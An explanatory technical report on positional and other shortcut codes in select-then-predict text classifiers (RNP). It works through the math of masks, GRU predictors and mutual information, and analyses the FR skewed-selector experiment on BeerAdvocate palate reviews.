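# Positional shortcuts in text classifiers that read selected tokens

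## What is a select-then-predict classifier, and what is its rationale meant to show?

A select-then-predict classifier labels a text in two stages. One network, the selector, keeps a few words of the text, and a second network, the predictor, assigns the label from those words alone. Suppose such a classifier correctly labels a beer review as positive, but the predictor used only whether the review's first word was among the kept words. The kept words are then presented as the explanation for the label, even though their meaning did not affect it.

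In *FR*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022) deliberately set up conditions for this failure in an experiment with real beer reviews. How the failure can arise depends on how the classifier's two networks pass information to each other, so this section describes the networks first.

### The two networks and their common objective

A program first splits a text into tokens, which are words and punctuation marks. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it (Liu and colleagues used lists of 100 numbers). A classifier turns the sequence of embeddings into a probability for each possible label. Training adjusts the classifier's parameters to lower a loss, usually cross-entropy. For a single review, cross-entropy is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. The loss is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9, 0.69 when it is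 0.5, and 2.3 when it is 0.1. It depends only on that probability, not on how the classifier arrived at it.

Ordinary neural classifiers give little indication of how they reach a prediction. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) proposed building the explanation into the classifier. Its model, which later papers call RNP, is still the usual baseline. The model is meant to select a rationale, which is a part of the text short enough for a person to read and sufficient for nearly the same prediction as the full text. In the paper's first example, a reviewer gives a beer five stars for its look, and the rationale is the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". The training data contains reviews and ratings but no marked phrases, so the model has to learn which phrases to select by learning to predict the ratings.

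For a review $X = [x_1, \ldots, x_l]$ of $l$ tokens, the procedure runs as follows. The selector (Lei and colleagues call it the generator, and many later papers do too) processes the whole review and computes, for every token, a probability of keeping it. A random draw from these probabilities produces the mask $M = [m_1, \ldots, m_l]$, with a one for each kept token and a zero for each dropped one. Multiplying every embedding by its entry in the mask gives the rationale:

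$$Z = M \odot X = [m_1 x_1, \ldots, m_l x_l]$$

The predictor receives $Z$ and outputs the label probabilities. Training adjusts the parameters of both networks, $\theta_s$ for the selector and $\theta_p$ for the predictor, to minimise one and the same loss over the training set:

$$\min_{\theta_s,\, \theta_p} \sum_{(X,Y)} H\big(Y, \mathrm{pred}(M \odot X)\big)$$

Here $Y$ is the correct label and $H$ the cross-entropy. (Lei and colleagues predicted numerical ratings and so used squared error; cross-entropy came in when later work reduced the ratings to positive and negative.)

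The multiplication turns each dropped token into a vector of zeros in $Z$ and leaves the kept tokens in their original places, so the predictor receives the gaps along with the words. *Explainability as statistical inference* (2022) restates the model with a padding value in the empty slots, which has the same effect, and mentions passing on only the kept tokens as an alternative when the predictor can accept inputs of varying size.

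Training the selector poses a technical problem, because a mask entry jumps from zero to one and the loss has no useful derivative with respect to a jump. Averaging over all possible masks is no way out either, since a review of $l$ tokens has $2^l$ of them. Lei and colleagues used a policy gradient: draw a few masks, compute the cost of each, and shift the selector's probabilities away from the expensive masks and towards the cheap ones. The method rests on the identity

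$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{cost}] = \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{cost} \cdot \nabla \log p(M \mid X)]$$

where the gradient is taken over the selector's parameters and the right-hand side needs only samples. Bao, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales*, chose the Gumbel-softmax method for the sake of faster and more stable convergence. It adds random noise to the selector's scores and replaces the hard draw with a smooth approximation that lets derivatives through. With either method, the selector learns which words are worth keeping only through the predictor's loss on them.

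### The price on length and fragments

Left to the prediction loss alone, the selector could keep the entire review, which is certainly sufficient and explains nothing. RNP therefore adds a penalty on the mask. Liu and colleagues use this version:

$$\Omega(M) = \lambda_1 \left| \frac{\lVert M \rVert}{l} - \alpha \right| + \lambda_2 \sum_t |m_t - m_{t-1}|$$

$\lVert M \rVert$ is the number of kept tokens, so the first term grows as the kept share moves away from a target $\alpha$ in either direction. The second term counts the places where the mask switches between keeping and dropping. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much each term matters relative to the prediction loss. If a selector keeps 15 tokens of a 100-token review and the target is 15%, the first term is zero. The second term counts two switches if those tokens form one unbroken run in the middle of the review, and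 up to 30 if they are scattered. Lei and colleagues set no target and penalized every kept token.

The penalty discourages fragmented selections but does not prevent them. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) gives the example of a review that describes a beer as cloudy, full of sediment and looking like swamp water, from which an RNP model selected "really cloudy lots", "yellow", "no" and "no". Neither term of the penalty depends on what the selected words mean, so a short, unbroken run of irrelevant words receives the same penalty as an equally short, unbroken run of relevant ones.

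### What the hard mask guarantees

The design is attractive because it uses a hard mask of zeros and ones, so a reader can cross out everything outside the rationale and know that the predictor never received it. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) calls this property "certification of exclusion", meaning that a token outside the rationale is guaranteed to make no contribution to the prediction. Soft attention, the main alternative, gives every token a weight between zero and one and offers no such guarantee, since a token with a low weight can still affect the prediction considerably.

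Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, describe what people would do with such a guarantee. Someone who disputes a decision can point to a dropped passage and say that the model wrongly ignored it, or point to the kept passage and say that it supports a different conclusion. A developer can sort errors into those where the model kept the wrong part of the text and those where it drew the wrong conclusion from the right part. And a user who does not know the correct answer can trust the model more or less according to whether it kept sensible words. (They also object to the term "rationale", because it suggests human intent behind the selection; it has stuck all the same.)

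The certificate is not enough for any of these uses. It covers the direct path into the predictor, but the selector has read the whole review, so the dropped text can still influence the prediction by affecting which tokens the selector keeps. If the pattern of kept tokens itself encodes the label, as in the beer review at the start, the certificate is still true, but a person reading the rationale learns nothing from it.

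### The reviews and the scores

Most of the experiments on this problem use two collections of reviews. McAuley, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2012) assembled the first, from the website BeerAdvocate, in *Learning Attitudes and Attributes from Multi-Aspect Reviews*. It contains 1,586,259 reviews, each with an overall rating and separate ratings for look, smell, taste and feel. Later papers use "appearance", "aroma" and "palate" for look, smell and feel. The separate ratings make the data useful for testing rationales, because a model that predicts the smell rating should keep the words about smell and drop the many words about other things.

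To check this, someone has to mark which words are about which aspect. McAuley and colleagues first tried crowd workers, whose labels agreed with the researchers' own in only about 30% of cases. They then hired two people who could answer questions about beer, and who independently assigned every sentence in 1,000 reviews to an aspect. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. So the human marks on the beer reviews cover whole sentences about an aspect, not just the words that express praise or blame.

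The ratings a review gives to different aspects are correlated, at 0.64 on average. For each aspect, Lei and colleagues therefore kept only the reviews whose rating was hardest to predict from the other four aspects' ratings, which left 80,000 to 90,000 reviews per aspect. Bao and colleagues then converted the ratings, which run from 0 to 1, into two classes, with 0.4 or less as negative and 0.6 or more as positive.

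The second collection, HotelReview, consists of TripAdvisor reviews with ratings for location, service and cleanliness. Ratings below three stars count as negative and those above three as positive. Bao and colleagues had five students mark rationales in 200 reviews per aspect and told them to keep the marked text short and coherent but sufficient to support the label. Location reviews average 157 tokens, of which the students marked about 13.

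Papers in this line report three main numbers. Accuracy is the share of reviews that the predictor labels correctly. The share of tokens kept shows whether the length penalty did its work, and it matters for fair comparison, because a model that keeps more text catches more of the marked words. Rationale F1 measures the overlap between the kept tokens and the tokens that people marked. It combines precision $P$, the share of kept tokens that people also marked, with recall $R$, the share of marked tokens that the selector kept:

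$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

If annotators marked ten tokens and the selector kept eight, six of which the annotators had also marked, precision is 75%, recall is 60% and F1 is about 67%.

Liu and colleagues give these figures for an ordinary RNP model:

| Aspect | Training reviews | Marked reviews (positive / negative) | Tokens marked | Tokens kept by RNP | Accuracy | Rationale F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
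| Beer, appearance | 33,782 | 923 / 13 | 18.5% | 18.7% | 84.0% | 72.3% |
| Beer, aroma | 30,338 | 848 / 29 | 15.6% | 15.1% | 85.2% | 58.1% |
| Beer, palate | 27,304 | 785 / 20 | 12.4% | 13.4% | 90.0% | 65.5% |
| Hotel, location | 14,472 | 104 / 96 | 8.5% | 8.8% | 97.5% | 47.1% |
| Hotel, service | 101,484 | 101 / 99 | 11.5% | 11.0% | 97.5% | 33.5% |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 150,098 | 99 / 101 | 8.9% | 10.5% | 96.0% | 31.6% |

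Randomly selecting 12.4% of the tokens in the palate reviews would give an F1 of roughly 12%, and RNP scores far above that everywhere. But accuracy and F1 do not move together. The hotel models label at least 96% of reviews correctly, yet their rationales mostly miss what the students marked. This alone does not show a fault in the hotel models, since the students marked one sufficient passage and a review may well contain others. For beer, the training reviews are half positive and half negative, but nearly all the marked ones are positive (785 against 20 for palate), so F1 is very weak evidence of how the selector handles negative reviews.

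### Shortcut, faithfulness, plausibility

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions, such as those of real use. The rule works on data like the training data without relying on what the task is meant to test. In the beer reviews, for example, the ratings are correlated, so a model can predict the palate rating fairly well from the sentences about colour and foam, but it will go wrong on a beer that looks good and feels thin in the mouth. That shortcut uses words, whereas a positional shortcut, the subject of this report, uses the positions of the selected tokens.

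The other two terms, faithfulness and plausibility, describe explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the process behind a prediction, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. An explanation can have one without the other. For the beer review at the start, "the first token was kept" would be faithful but not plausible, because no one would accept it as a reason to call a beer good. They illustrate the opposite case with a system that has an extra component, trained on justifications written by people, that writes a justification after the prediction is made. Its output will sound right but may have nothing to do with how the model reached its prediction. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst thing to give a judge who relies on a prediction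 that a defendant will reoffend.

By this distinction, rationale F1 measures plausibility, since it compares the kept tokens with what people would have marked. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human marks to judge faithfulness at all. They extend this warning to models with a built-in explanation, because the claim that such a model is interpretable needs the same testing as any other. Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on proxies with differing assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still counts measuring faithfulness as an open problem, because conclusions can change with the task and the model.

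## How can the choice of tokens carry the answer?

The selector reads the whole review before it keeps anything, so it can work out the label by itself and pass the result to the predictor through the mask. Lei and colleagues built it as a bidirectional recurrent network, which goes through the text once from each end and updates a list of numbers, its state, at every token. The probability of keeping token $t$ is

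$$p(m_t = 1 \mid X) = \sigma\big(W[\overrightarrow{h}_t ; \overleftarrow{h}_t] + b\big)$$

where $\overrightarrow{h}_t$ is the state of the pass from the left, $\overleftarrow{h}_t$ the state of the pass from the right, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from zero to one. At the first token, the pass from the right has already covered the entire review. An ordinary sentiment classifier could compute its output from this same state with this same formula. So the part of the selector that decides whether to keep the first token has everything it needs to decide whether the review is positive, and training can make these one and the same decision.

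### Keeping only the first word or only the last

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* gives a toy example in which the text always determines its label $Y$, which is 0 or 1. The selector keeps only the first word when $Y = 0$ and only the last word when $Y = 1$. The predictor can then be right every time by checking which end of the text the word came from. *Learning Robust Rationales for Model Explainability* (Hu and Yu, 2024) illustrates the same failure with sentences about beer, but swaps the classes, so the first word marks the positive class. For the positive sentence "This beer poured out a beautiful clear dark gold color", the selector keeps only "This".

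The toy example matters because it passes most of a reasonable definition of a good rationale. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* sets three conditions, where $R$ is the rationale and $R^c$ the text with the rationale removed:

$$\text{Sufficiency:}\quad p(Y \mid R) = p(Y \mid X)$$

$$\text{Compactness:}\quad \sum_t m_t \le s, \qquad \sum_t |m_t - m_{t-1}| \le c$$

$$\text{Comprehensiveness:}\quad H(Y \mid R^c) \ge H(Y \mid R) + h$$

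Here $s$, $c$ and $h$ are constants, and $H(Y \mid R)$ is the entropy of the label given the rationale, meaning the uncertainty about the label that remains once the rationale is known. (The literature uses the letter $H$ for cross-entropy as well.)

In the toy example, sufficiency holds because the full text determines the label, and so does which end of the review the selected word came from. Compactness holds easily, since the mask keeps one word and switches once. Comprehensiveness fails because the dropped text leaves no uncertainty about the label. It is nearly the whole review, and the gap at one end also reveals the label. Both entropies are therefore zero, so the condition would require $0 \ge h$, which is false for any positive $h$.

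RNP's training objective has a prediction loss, which corresponds to sufficiency, and a penalty on the mask, which corresponds to compactness. It has no term for comprehensiveness, so nothing in it counts against the toy solution. (One remedy supplies the missing term with a second predictor that reads the dropped words.)

### How a predictor detects a missing first token

A simpler code uses the first token alone. The selector keeps it in positive reviews and drops it in negative ones, and the rest of the mask can be anything. Liu and colleagues planted this code on purpose in the *FR* experiment. Take a six-token review whose fourth and fifth tokens form a phrase worth keeping. Depending on the selector's guess at the label, the predictor receives one of these:

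$$\text{positive: } [x_1, 0, 0, x_4, x_5, 0] \qquad \text{negative: } [0, 0, 0, x_4, x_5, 0]$$

A person looking at either rationale sees a sensible phrase, perhaps with a stray word in front, but the predictor can ignore the phrase and check whether the first slot is empty.

It can do so because multiplying an embedding by zero empties the slot without removing it. Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, write out a predictor of this kind: at every token the recurrent network takes in its previous state and the masked embedding, so it makes a step for dropped tokens too. Most models in this line use a gated recurrent unit (GRU), whose update mixes the old state with a new candidate:

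$$h_t = (1 - u_t) \odot h_{t-1} + u_t \odot n_t$$

Both the mixing weights $u_t$ and the candidate $n_t$ depend on the current input and the previous state, which starts at zero. If the selector drops the first token, the input is also zero, and the new state reduces to $\sigma(b_u) \odot \tanh(b_n)$. Because $b_u$ and $b_n$ are constants of the trained network, this vector is the same for every review. If the selector keeps the first token, the state depends on that word's embedding and generally differs from this vector.

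In the *FR* models, max-pooling comes next: for each coordinate of the state, the predictor takes the largest value found anywhere in the text, and a linear layer turns these maxima into a prediction. Max-pooling discards where each maximum occurred, which might seem to destroy a positional code. But the recurrent network can turn position into a value before the pooling. Only at the first token is the previous state exactly zero, since even a step on an empty slot normally moves it. Training can therefore produce a coordinate that rises when a word arrives on a zero state and stays low everywhere else. The maximum of that coordinate is high if the selector kept the first token and low if it did not, and the linear layer needs nothing more. (The coordinate has to rise for whatever word opens the review, but many beer reviews open with the same few, such as "appearance" or "a".)

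The classifier of Bastings and colleagues uses the final state of each pass instead of pooling. The right-to-left pass ends at the first token, so an empty first slot affects that pass's last update. A predictor that pooled the embeddings directly, without a recurrent network, could not use position, because it would compute the same maxima wherever a word stood.

A transformer processes all tokens in parallel and gets their order from position embeddings, one vector $p_t$ per slot, which it adds to the word embedding $x_t$. The first slot then contains $x_1 + p_1$ if the selector kept the word and $p_1$ alone if it did not. An attention head, the component that gathers information from other slots, can locate the first slot by $p_1$ and copy whatever else is there. If an implementation blanks the slot completely or blocks attention to it, the remaining tokens still have $p_2$, $p_3$ and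 so on attached, and the network could detect that $p_1$ is missing. This matters in practice because Storek, Subbiah and McKeown (2023), in *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection*, feed the masked text directly into BERT, a pretrained transformer.

The model may delete the unselected tokens and close the gaps, which would fit Lei and colleagues' description of the selector's output as a shorter sequence of words. In the six-token review, the predictor would then receive $[x_1, x_4, x_5]$ or $[x_4, x_5]$. Deletion removes the tokens' original positions, and the first slot is filled either way, so the predictor can no longer check for a gap. But weaker versions of the code remain in length and vocabulary. The positive version is one token longer and begins with a word that typically opens a review. In the first-or-last code, the last token is usually a full stop, which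 a predictor can recognise without knowing its position.

### How much information fits into a mask

The amount of information is easy to calculate. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, and therefore also the uncertainty about the label when half the reviews are positive. The mutual information between the label and some signal $B$ is the amount by which knowing $B$ reduces that uncertainty:

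$$I(Y; B) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid B)$$

Let $B$ record whether the selector kept the first token, and suppose it agrees with the label in a share $a$ of the reviews, equally often in both classes. Then

$$I(Y; B) = 1 + a \log_2 a + (1 - a) \log_2 (1 - a)$$

In the strongest setting of the *FR* experiment, the selector's first-token decision matched the label 75.5% of the time before joint training began. The decision therefore carried $1 - 0.306 - 0.497$, or about 0.20 bits, of information about the label. The table also gives the cross-entropy of a predictor that uses only this decision, in nats, the units of the training loss.

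| Agreement of the first-token signal with the label | Information about the label | Loss when using only this signal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 bits | 0.69 |
| 63.1% | 0.05 bits | 0.66 |
| 75.5% | 0.20 bits | 0.56 |
| 90% | 0.53 bits | 0.33 |
| 100% | 1 bit | 0 |

So 0.20 bits is a modest amount, but it already lets the predictor label three reviews in four correctly without reading a word.

The full mask can carry far more than the one bit needed for a two-way label. Choosing one token out of 100 can carry up to $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6 bits. Choosing an unbroken run of 15 tokens can carry almost as much, about 6.4 bits, because the run can start in 86 places in a 100-token review. An unrestricted choice of 15 tokens can carry about 58 bits.

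*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) describes how the selector can use the surplus to encode its confidence as well as its predicted label. The predictor maps each possible mask to a set of label probabilities.

They also prove that the best solution to the joint objective keeps at most one feature per example if the input fully determines the label, there are no more classes than input features, and the penalty grows with every feature kept. In the proof, the selector classifies the input and encodes the class in its choice of which feature to keep.

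The result does not apply exactly to reviews, because a review does not fully determine its rating. The result also requires a penalty like Lei and colleagues' original one. With a target of 15 tokens instead, the selector has to keep about 15, although one of them is still enough to carry the code.

Jethani and colleagues show the effect on images of handwritten digits, using a selector and predictor trained together with a method called L2X. Even when the selector could keep only one pixel, the predictor classified the digit correctly 96.0% of the time. The choice of pixel can encode the digit, because choosing one of an image's 784 pixels can convey up to 9.6 bits and identifying one of ten digits takes only 3.3. The brightness of a single pixel could not distinguish ten digits that accurately.

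Encoding can also be partial, where the predictor uses both the kept features and the information carried by which features were kept. Jethani and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts mortality in patients with chest pain. If troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, cardiac imaging is the relevant evidence. If it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more informative. A selector can use the troponin value to choose between the images and keep only the chosen one. The predictor can then infer from the type of image whether troponin was abnormal, so the troponin value affects every prediction but appears in no explanation.

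### What the penalty charges for a code

The penalty on length and fragments does little to prevent this. Its second term sums $|m_t - m_{t-1}|$ over the text, so the penalty for keeping the first token depends on where the sum begins. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) starts it at $t = 2$, and Bastings and colleagues' version covers the same pairs of neighbouring tokens. Neither adds an imaginary dropped token before the text. An isolated first token therefore causes one switch, from keeping to dropping, whereas an isolated token in the interior causes two. In the six-token review, the mask $(0,0,0,1,1,0)$ has two switches. Keeping the first token as well raises the count to three, and keeping the second token instead raises it to four. If an implementation pads the start with a zero, an isolated first token also causes two switches.

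Selecting the first token can even reduce the number of switches. If the selector already keeps a phrase that starts at the second token, adding the first changes $(0,1,1,1,0)$ to $(1,1,1,1,0)$, which has one switch instead of two.

The length term doesn't prevent this code either. In a 100-token review, keeping one more token changes the kept share by one percentage point, and the selector can cancel that by dropping another token. A heavier penalty probably couldn't suppress the code without doing more damage elsewhere. A genuine phrase in the middle of a review is penalized for two switches and several tokens, so a weight high enough to outweigh the benefit of keeping a single first token would penalize even more heavily the phrases the selector is supposed to find.

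### Codes in position, in words and in number

The selector can also encode its predicted class in the identity or number of the tokens it keeps. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes a code in which the selector keeps a single comma for one class and a single full stop for the other. This code works wherever the punctuation appears in the review. Jacovi and Goldberg add codes based on the number of tokens, such as keeping more than half for one class and fewer for the other, and stranger ones based on the count of capital letters or the distance between dashes.

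The differences matter for what a predictor can read and what a penalty can reach:

| Where the code is | Example | Dropped tokens become zeros | Dropped tokens deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | first token kept or dropped | readable if the predictor processes order | no longer directly readable, though length and typical opening words may give it away |
| Token identity | comma or full stop | readable | readable |
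| Number | many or few tokens | readable | readable, as the length of the sequence |

Only the code in number runs directly into the length term, and a small difference around the target costs little.

In a trained model, the types can be hard to tell apart. Liu and colleagues show a negative aroma review in *FR* from which RNP kept only a dash. The 2025 paper includes a positive appearance review, labelled "cherry-picked" in its caption, from which RNP kept only a full stop. The predictions were right in both cases. But a review contains many full stops, so a selector that keeps one also chooses its position. A single example cannot show whether the predictor used the mark or its position, or whether there was a consistent code at all.

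A selector can also encode the label in its choice of words that look like reasons for it. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* reports that when RNP was trained on sentences about a beer's appearance with a tight length limit, the selector tended to keep colour words such as "dark-brown" and "yellow". Most of these descriptions begin with a colour, so the selector nearly always had one to keep. The paper suggests that the selector used some colours to signal a positive label and others to signal a negative one. Accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for a classifier that read the full text, which is consistent with a code that generalises poorly. But drinkers do have preferences about colour, so some of those words may have been real, though weak, evidence.

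### Why mutual information cannot separate a code from a reason

The usual theoretical account of these models is that the selector looks for the rationale with the highest mutual information with the label:

$$Z^* = \arg\max_Z I(Y; Z) = \arg\max_Z \big(H(Y) - H(Y \mid Z)\big) = \arg\min_Z H(Y \mid Z)$$

The last step holds because $H(Y)$ depends only on the data, not on which tokens are selected. The lowest cross-entropy any predictor can reach from $Z$ is $H(Y \mid Z)$, so training both networks to minimise cross-entropy is a way of maximising mutual information.

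Mutual information depends only on how often each rationale occurs with each label, so replacing each rationale with a distinct arbitrary symbol leaves the value unchanged. A selector that keeps "delicious" in every positive review and "awful" in every negative one reaches one bit, and so does a selector that keeps or drops the first token depending on the label. Mutual information does not measure what matters to a human reader, which is whether the kept words support the label.

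A code can work even when the kept tokens are independent of the label in the original data, because the selector's choices can create a correlation, as Liu and colleagues explain in the 2025 paper. Suppose 100 reviews, half of them positive, all contain full stops. Knowing that a review contains a full stop leaves the probability that it is positive at 0.5. If the selector keeps a full stop in 45 of the positive reviews and 5 of the negative ones, 90% of the rationales with a full stop belong to positive reviews, and the mutual information between rationale and label rises from zero to 0.53 bits. The formula above treats $P(Y \mid Z)$ as a property of language and labels, but training only supplies $P(Y \mid Z, g)$, where $g$ is the current selector.

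The same distinction means that the first-or-last code is sufficient only given the selector that produced it. If the kept word or pixel had been picked without regard to the rest of the input, "This" in a review or the single pixel in a digit image would predict almost nothing. Tests for encoding use this difference.

Storek and colleagues point out that high mutual information does not rule out ordinary shortcuts either, such as predicting the appearance rating from praise for the taste. But with these shortcuts the predictor does read the words, and the rationale shows which ones, so a person can notice the mistake.

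The objective can even favour a code over a phrase that explains the label. A rationale cannot carry more information about the label than the review it is computed from, and a short phrase will often carry less because reviewers hedge and contradict themselves. With a code, the selector can use the whole review to predict the label and pass on only that prediction.

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* reports an experiment that fits this reasoning, in which predictions improved while the selected words became worse as reasons. The selector received an additional input, the label that a separate classifier had predicted from the full text. With 10% of the words kept, accuracy on the appearance aspect rose from 82.05% to 87.10%, close to the 87.59% that a classifier reaches with the whole review, but precision against the human marks fell from 86.14% to 68.37%. In a harder version of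 the task, which used only the sentences about appearance, an independent predictor trained on the dropped words reached 85.8% accuracy, compared with 74.6% for the words that an ordinary RNP selector dropped. Most of the evidence was therefore still outside the rationale. These figures do not identify the code, and a positional code is only one candidate.

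## What happened when a selector was trained to signal through the first token?

In the *FR* experiment, Liu and colleagues chose the code themselves and trained a selector to use it. They then trained that selector together with a fresh predictor in the usual way. They used this skewed-selector test ("skewed generator" in the paper) to find out whether the pair would still learn to select the words that matter.

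### How the test plants the code

In the first stage the selector trains alone, as a classifier whose only output is its decision about the first token. The label of the review serves as the correct value of $m_1$, so the selector learns to keep the first token of a positive review and to drop the first token of a negative one. With $Y = 1$ for positive, this amounts to minimising

$$-\sum_{(X,Y)} \Big[ Y \log p(m_1 = 1 \mid X) + (1 - Y) \log\big(1 - p(m_1 = 1 \mid X)\big) \Big]$$

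Training stops once the selector's accuracy at this task passes 60%, 65%, 70% or 75%. Accuracy climbs so quickly in the first few epochs (passes through the training data) that Liu and colleagues could not stop training exactly at the threshold, so they report the accuracy each selector reached. For the RNP models, this ranged from 63.1% to 75.5%.

In the second stage, the selector starts from these weights, the predictor starts from random weights, and the two train together on the ordinary RNP objective. All other settings match the best run without skew, so only the selector's starting point is meant to differ. Both networks are small, each with a single-layer bidirectional GRU of 200 units. Liu and colleagues tested only the palate aspect of BeerAdvocate. They chose it because earlier work found it harder to learn than the other aspects, and because RNP and their own FR model select about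 equally well on it when the selector starts without skew.

The first stage has two side effects that matter for interpreting the results. First, its loss has no term for later tokens, but the selector computes every token's probability with the same weights. Training on the first token therefore shifts the other probabilities too, and later entries in the mask may also reveal the label. Second, this selector has been trained to predict palate ratings from whole reviews, whereas an ordinary RNP selector never trains on the labels directly. This should, if anything, help it, so if it then selects badly, the cause is probably not a failure to learn how reviews describe a good or bad palate.

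### The results

These are the figures for RNP, with the run without skew in the first row. The last column gives the F1 that a selector would get on average by keeping the same share of tokens at random, and is not from the paper.

| Pretraining threshold | First-token accuracy reached | Tokens kept | Final accuracy | Precision | Recall | Rationale F1 | F1 of random selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
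| no skew | – | 13.4% | 90.0% | 63.1% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 12.9% |
| 60% | 63.1% | 13.1% | 87.2% | 42.8% | 45.1% | 43.9% | 12.7% |
| 65% | 66.6% | 14.0% | 83.9% | 40.3% | 45.4% | 42.7% | 13.2% |
| 70% | 71.3% | 14.7% | 84.1% | 10.0% | 11.7% | 10.8% | 13.5% |
| 75% | 75.5% | 14.7% | 87.6% | 8.1% | 9.6% | 8.8% | 13.5% |

Accuracy did not track F1. The strongest skew produced the worst rationales but the highest accuracy of the skewed runs. Comparing the first and last skewed models by accuracy alone would slightly favor the last, even though its F1 was 35 points lower.

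Even the mildest skew, in which the first-token decision matched the label 63.1% of the time, lowered F1 by more than 21 points. With balanced classes, such a decision carries only about 0.05 bits of information about the label. The next large drop came between 66.6% and 71.3%, where the information rises from 0.08 to 0.14 bits and F1 falls from 42.7% to 10.8%. There may be a tipping point in that range, but four settings are too few to locate it. The table also gives a single figure for each setting, with no spread over repeated runs, so we can't tell whether another random start would move it.

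### Why one signalling token does not explain the fall

Keeping the first token costs almost nothing in F1, so the code by itself cannot account for these numbers. Take a 100-token review of which annotators marked 12.4 tokens (the average share) and the selector keeps 15. Suppose it spends one token on the code and chooses the other 14 as well as the model without skew did, with a precision of 63.1%. Then about 8.8 of the kept tokens are marked ones, which gives

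$$P = \frac{8.8}{15} \approx 59\%, \qquad R = \frac{8.8}{12.4} \approx 71\%, \qquad F_1 \approx 64\%$$

This is only slightly below the score without skew. A selector could send the code and still show the reader a good rationale.

Only about one of the trained selector's 15 tokens falls in a marked passage, a precision of 8.1%. The obvious explanation is that the predictor no longer needed the other 14. If the first token already lowers the loss, good palate words lower it by less than they otherwise would, so training pushes the selector towards them less strongly.

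Results from the repaired models suggest that the first stage did not damage the selector so badly that any model would have failed from that start, since FR's own F1 stayed above 50% in all four settings. A sharper control, which Liu and colleagues do not report, would have been to pretrain the first-token decision on random labels for the same number of steps. If F1 had collapsed there too, the fault would lie in the disturbed weights and not in the signal.

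### Why the last two rows fall below chance

A random selection has an expected precision equal to the share of marked tokens, 12.4%, and an expected recall equal to the share of kept tokens. At 14.7% kept this gives

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.124 \times 0.147}{0.124 + 0.147} \approx 13.5\%$$

The models in the last two rows score 10.8% and 8.8%. Chance would most easily explain such low scores if each rationale were one block lying wholly inside or wholly outside the marked passage. In that case, the precision of a random selection over the 805 marked palate reviews would have a standard deviation of about 1.2 percentage points. The last row's precision of 8.1% is more than three standard deviations below the 12.4% expected from random selection. The 10.0% in the row above is about two below, which is weaker evidence against chance.

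So the strongest skew seems to have pushed the selection away from the palate passages. The order in which people describe beer is a more likely reason than stray punctuation, which would fall in the annotated passages at about the chance rate because the annotators marked whole sentences, full stops included. Liu and colleagues mention, in describing another experiment, that the first sentence of a beer review is usually about appearance. The penalty on fragments is also smaller when the selector continues from a first token it already keeps (one switch) than when it adds a separate phrase further on (three switches). A selector that keeps the first token for the code could therefore reach its target of about 12 to 15 tokens with the smallest penalty by selecting the words that follow, which are about colour and foam.

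This would show up in the marked reviews because nearly all of them are positive, and the code requires the selector to pick the first token in positive reviews and no others. This is a guess, though, since the paper does not give the positions of the skewed selectors' tokens within the reviews.

### What the predictor was using

At the strongest skew, the code as planted would let a predictor label 75.5% of reviews correctly, but the final accuracy was 87.6%. Three explanations could account for the extra 12 points, and the published figures are not enough to choose between them.

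**The code may have become more reliable.** Pretraining stopped early, while accuracy was still rising, so the selector had room to improve, and joint training would push it in that direction. Suppose the predictor gives the positive label a probability of 0.755 when the first token is present and 0.245 when it is missing. For a positive review the loss is then 0.28 if the selector keeps the token and 1.41 if it drops it. With a keep probability of $p$, the expected loss is

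$$0.28\,p + 1.41\,(1 - p) = 1.41 - 1.13\,p$$

Training lowers this by raising $p$. For negative reviews, the signs are reversed, so training lowers $p$. The selector therefore keeps learning what it learned in the first stage, now through the predictor. If the predictor used only the first token, that decision must have matched the label in 87.6% of the test reviews by the end. With balanced classes, the information it carries about the label would have increased from 0.20 to 0.46 bits.

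**The predictor may have combined the code with other cues.** It also received about 14 other tokens from a 100-token review, and words about colour or taste can help predict the palate rating. *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses a toy case to show how strong such a cue can be. A hidden factor such as the brand's reputation makes both taste and smell good or bad, each with 90% reliability, and the smell rating follows the actual smell with 90% reliability. If the taste is good, the smell is good with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$, and the smell rating is positive with probability $0.82 \times 0.9 + 0.18 \times 0.1 = 0.756$. With these invented numbers, comments on the wrong aspect predict the rating as well as the planted token does.

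Two independent yes-or-no cues of this strength are no better than one, because there is nothing to decide between them when they disagree. But a majority of three would be right in about 85% of cases, and a majority of five in about 90%. A predictor could therefore have reached 87.6% with the first token as only one cue among several. (Lei and colleagues' filtering, which this data has gone through, makes the other aspects weaker guides than in the toy case.)

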